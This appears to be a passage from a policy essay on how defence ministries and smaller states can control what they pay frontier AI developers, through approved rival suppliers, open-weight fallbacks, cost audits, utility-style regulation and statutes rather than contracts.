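A ministry can limit what its existing developer charges at renewal by paying to keep a second developer approved. Suppose changing supplier would cost £12 million if no rival were approved, but £4 million if a rival's model had already passed the ministry's security checks. Over a two-year renewal, the existing developer could charge up to £6 million a year more than the rival in the first case and £2 million a year more in the second. Keeping the rival approved would be worthwhile at £1.5 million a year, because it could save the ministry up to £4 million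 a year.

**Compulsory powers** could help a government obtain existing chips in an emergency, but they are much less useful for a model that needs constant maintenance, because an unwilling company can obey an order and still put its weakest engineers on the work. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government go to the front of a contractor's production queue without owning the company, according to TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization and what it means for AI* (2026). It is unclear how far the law reaches. According to jhallard's blog post *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, nobody had settled how officials could have used it to change Anthropic's terms in February 2026. Frequent threats to use these powers would also give other developers a reason to avoid defence work.

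**The ability to switch** is the best source of bargaining power, because it does not depend on how much the government spends. A customer that provides 0.2% of a developer's revenue can still refuse a high price if it has an alternative. Open-weight models help most, since the ministry can keep one running on its own machines as a fallback. However, two of the three open-weight developers that Goldstein and Salib name in their 2026 essay on AI competition are Chinese, and many defence ministries would not use their models for secret work.

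The ministry should therefore spend its effort on portable data, its own tests and an approved alternative before it worries about volume.

### Smaller states

A state that spends £2 million a year on AI has almost no bargaining power. If a cost audit takes £300,000 of staff and accountants' time, it uses up 15% of the budget. Such a state would usually do better to buy general access at the commercial price, on short contracts, and to avoid custom work that only one supplier could do. If ten states split the audit equally, each could afford its £30,000 share.

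The main alternative is for the state to run an open-weight model itself. Forty chips at £2 an hour cost about £0.7 million a year, and three engineers might cost another £0.75 million. If the developer charges £4 per million tokens, the state would have to use about 360 billion tokens a year before running its own model became cheaper. Security or independence could justify doing so at lower usage. Bego (2026), writing for the think tank Chatham House, describes a growing number of countries that fear relying on others for AI and want alternatives they can trust.

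Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already build their own AI in public labs, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. Staffing such labs is difficult. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, disputed that experts' belief in the mission would let public bodies hire them cheaply, given what companies such as Meta and OpenAI pay. A small state needs fewer experts to run another developer's open-weight model than to train its own.

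### What others have proposed

Most published advice on buying AI concerns dependence on suppliers rather than price. *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, Eyre's 2024 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, recommends that US agencies use several cloud suppliers, ban fees for moving data out, and keep government data out of suppliers' own products. Suppliers would have to treat an agency as well as they treat their own business lines. Before buying anything, officials would also ask whether their own staff could build the system and whether the job needs AI at all.

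Most of these terms would add little to the cost of the contract above. Using several clouds is harder on a classified network, where each cloud needs approval. The paper contains no check on a supplier's costs or profits, so it would help a ministry leave an expensive developer but not judge whether the price was fair.

Corrado and Kattuman propose a "contestability check" for major purchases of AI, space and quantum technology. Officials would identify the dependence that a decision might create, and justify any limit on later competition as narrow and temporary. The two economists also favour smaller first commitments and a second supplier in strategic areas, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Governments urged to keep frontier-technology markets open* (2026). They draw their warning from the space industry, where SpaceX carried out 83% of American-licensed commercial launches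 in the 2024 financial year. The custom training trial follows their advice on small commitments. Under their check, officials would need a strong justification for an emergency reserve with a single developer.

Cooke's proposals for Britain cover the contract itself in the most detail, along with training for buyers and permanent testing facilities. Like the other two, they do not include a method of setting the price. They also raise the problem of fitting cost checks into a fast purchase. Since April 2026 the Ministry of Defence has had a three-month route for buying software and AI, while contracts above £20 million used to take six and a half years on average. American auditors took an average of 96 days to examine one proposal in 2024, which would take up the whole three months. A ministry could agree hourly rates for chips and engineers with each developer once a year, so that officials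 only had to check quantities when they placed a contract.

Several writers do want cost-based prices for AI, but for every customer, not only governments. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) describe how regulators of railways and telephone networks made companies publish their prices and charge similar customers alike. Sometimes the regulators also set the price, at a level that gave a reasonable return on investment. For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman would apply equal access and public prices to cloud companies, and possibly to developers. Sitaraman (2026) says in *AI as a Public Utility* that the law has long treated a company as a utility if high switching costs give it an effective monopoly over some of its users. That fairly describes a developer whose model a ministry has built into its classified work.

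If OpenAI and Anthropic fail on the stock market, Schneier and Sanders would have the United States take them over and run their computing like an electric utility, with strictly regulated prices. *After the AI Crash*, a March 2026 paper listed on Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* page, also includes utility-style regulation among reforms for Congress to consider after a collapse. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) called for such regulation without waiting for a collapse. Bryson (2026), in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, argues that such companies now operate across borders and need treaties between groups of willing countries.

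A utility regulator would have one large advantage over a ministry. It would see every customer's bill, so it could make sure that the shares of a training run's cost charged to customers added up to the total. But it would also have to decide how much training was reasonable for the whole industry, while a ministry has to judge only what it is buying.

### Is rivalry enough?

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the fullest case against price rules. Goldstein and Salib argue that training the best model is enormously expensive but matching it six months later is cheap, so free or low-cost models keep taking the leader's customers. Developers now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers, so a company with more users does not automatically pull ahead. Temporary profits also pay for the next advance. A price regulator would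 have to guess which research will succeed, and nobody can do that reliably.

This is a good argument for leaving general access to the market, as the contract above does, but it is weaker for the classified installation. A free model that is six months behind would still have to pass security checks, and the ministry would have to rebuild its tools around it. Goldstein and Salib leave out chips, which are half of the installation's target cost, and cloud computing, and they concede that those markets look more concentrated. They also observe that people may keep paying for a model they prefer even when another is cheaper or better on average, which gives the supplier some power over its price.

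Ramzanali and Rajan think a changing lead can be harmful too, because it can create a "serial monopoly" in which each leader exploits its customers for the few months before the next model arrives. Their figures show both concentration and competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88% of business spending on access to models in 2025, but OpenAI's share had fallen to 27%, from half at the end of 2023. A customer that can switch developers every few months gains from such changes, but one that has signed for two years may not.

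### Would cost rules drive the best suppliers away?

The paperwork need not be a serious obstacle. If two accountants and some legal advice cost the developer £0.6 million over the contract, that is under 3% of the price of the installation and custom training, and the ministry could pay it as an allowable cost. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because a developer that shows one government what it pays for chips may expect every large customer to ask for the same information.

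There is no well-known case of a frontier developer turning down a government because of cost checks, but governments have rarely asked for them. The risk of refusal is real, and it is greatest with the strongest developer because it has the most other customers.

But this objection and the previous one cannot both be fully right. If several developers are nearly as good as the leader, a ministry loses little when the leader refuses its terms. If no other developer comes close, competition will not hold the leader's price down, so the ministry needs cost data more. When the leader refuses, the ministry can ask the next developer for a quotation and see which case applies. If the gap in quality is too wide to accept, it can decide openly to pay for the leader's model without the data.

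### Contracts in place of law

Tillipman objects that the United States has begun to regulate military AI through private agreements, which bind only the parties who signed them and lack the public debate and permanence of a statute. When another contractor builds the model into its own system, the limits on the model's use may be in a separate commercial agreement that the government did not sign. A developer that believes the government has broken a limit may not get a remedy until months after the use it objected to. Tillipman also notes that OpenAI's deal leaves unclear whether the company's filters or the promise of lawful use should take precedence if the filters block a lawful request.

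She is right about surveillance and autonomous weapons. A ministry and a developer should not settle those questions between themselves, and the four-part contract is not meant to settle them. The same is true of the dangers that the models themselves pose to the public. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits. Anthropic had already circulated a draft federal bill in October, according to a Politico report that Merchant (2026) quotes in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. The bill would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant calls the bill self-serving. Whatever its merits, only a law could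 do what it proposes, because a customer can refuse to buy a dangerous model but cannot stop the developer selling it to everyone else.

Price and delivery suit a contract better, since they mostly concern the two parties. But a ministry that relies on contracts alone has to negotiate the same terms again for each one, with companies that need its money less than shipyards do. Eyre compares ways to apply such terms more widely. Officials can quickly add terms to a single contract, but those terms bind only the company that wins it. A president can order them across government, but the next president can cancel the order. Regulations last longer than orders, and statutes last longest.

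The American record on cost data supports using a statute. Before Congress made it law, officials often ignored the Pentagon's own rule that contractors must certify their cost data.
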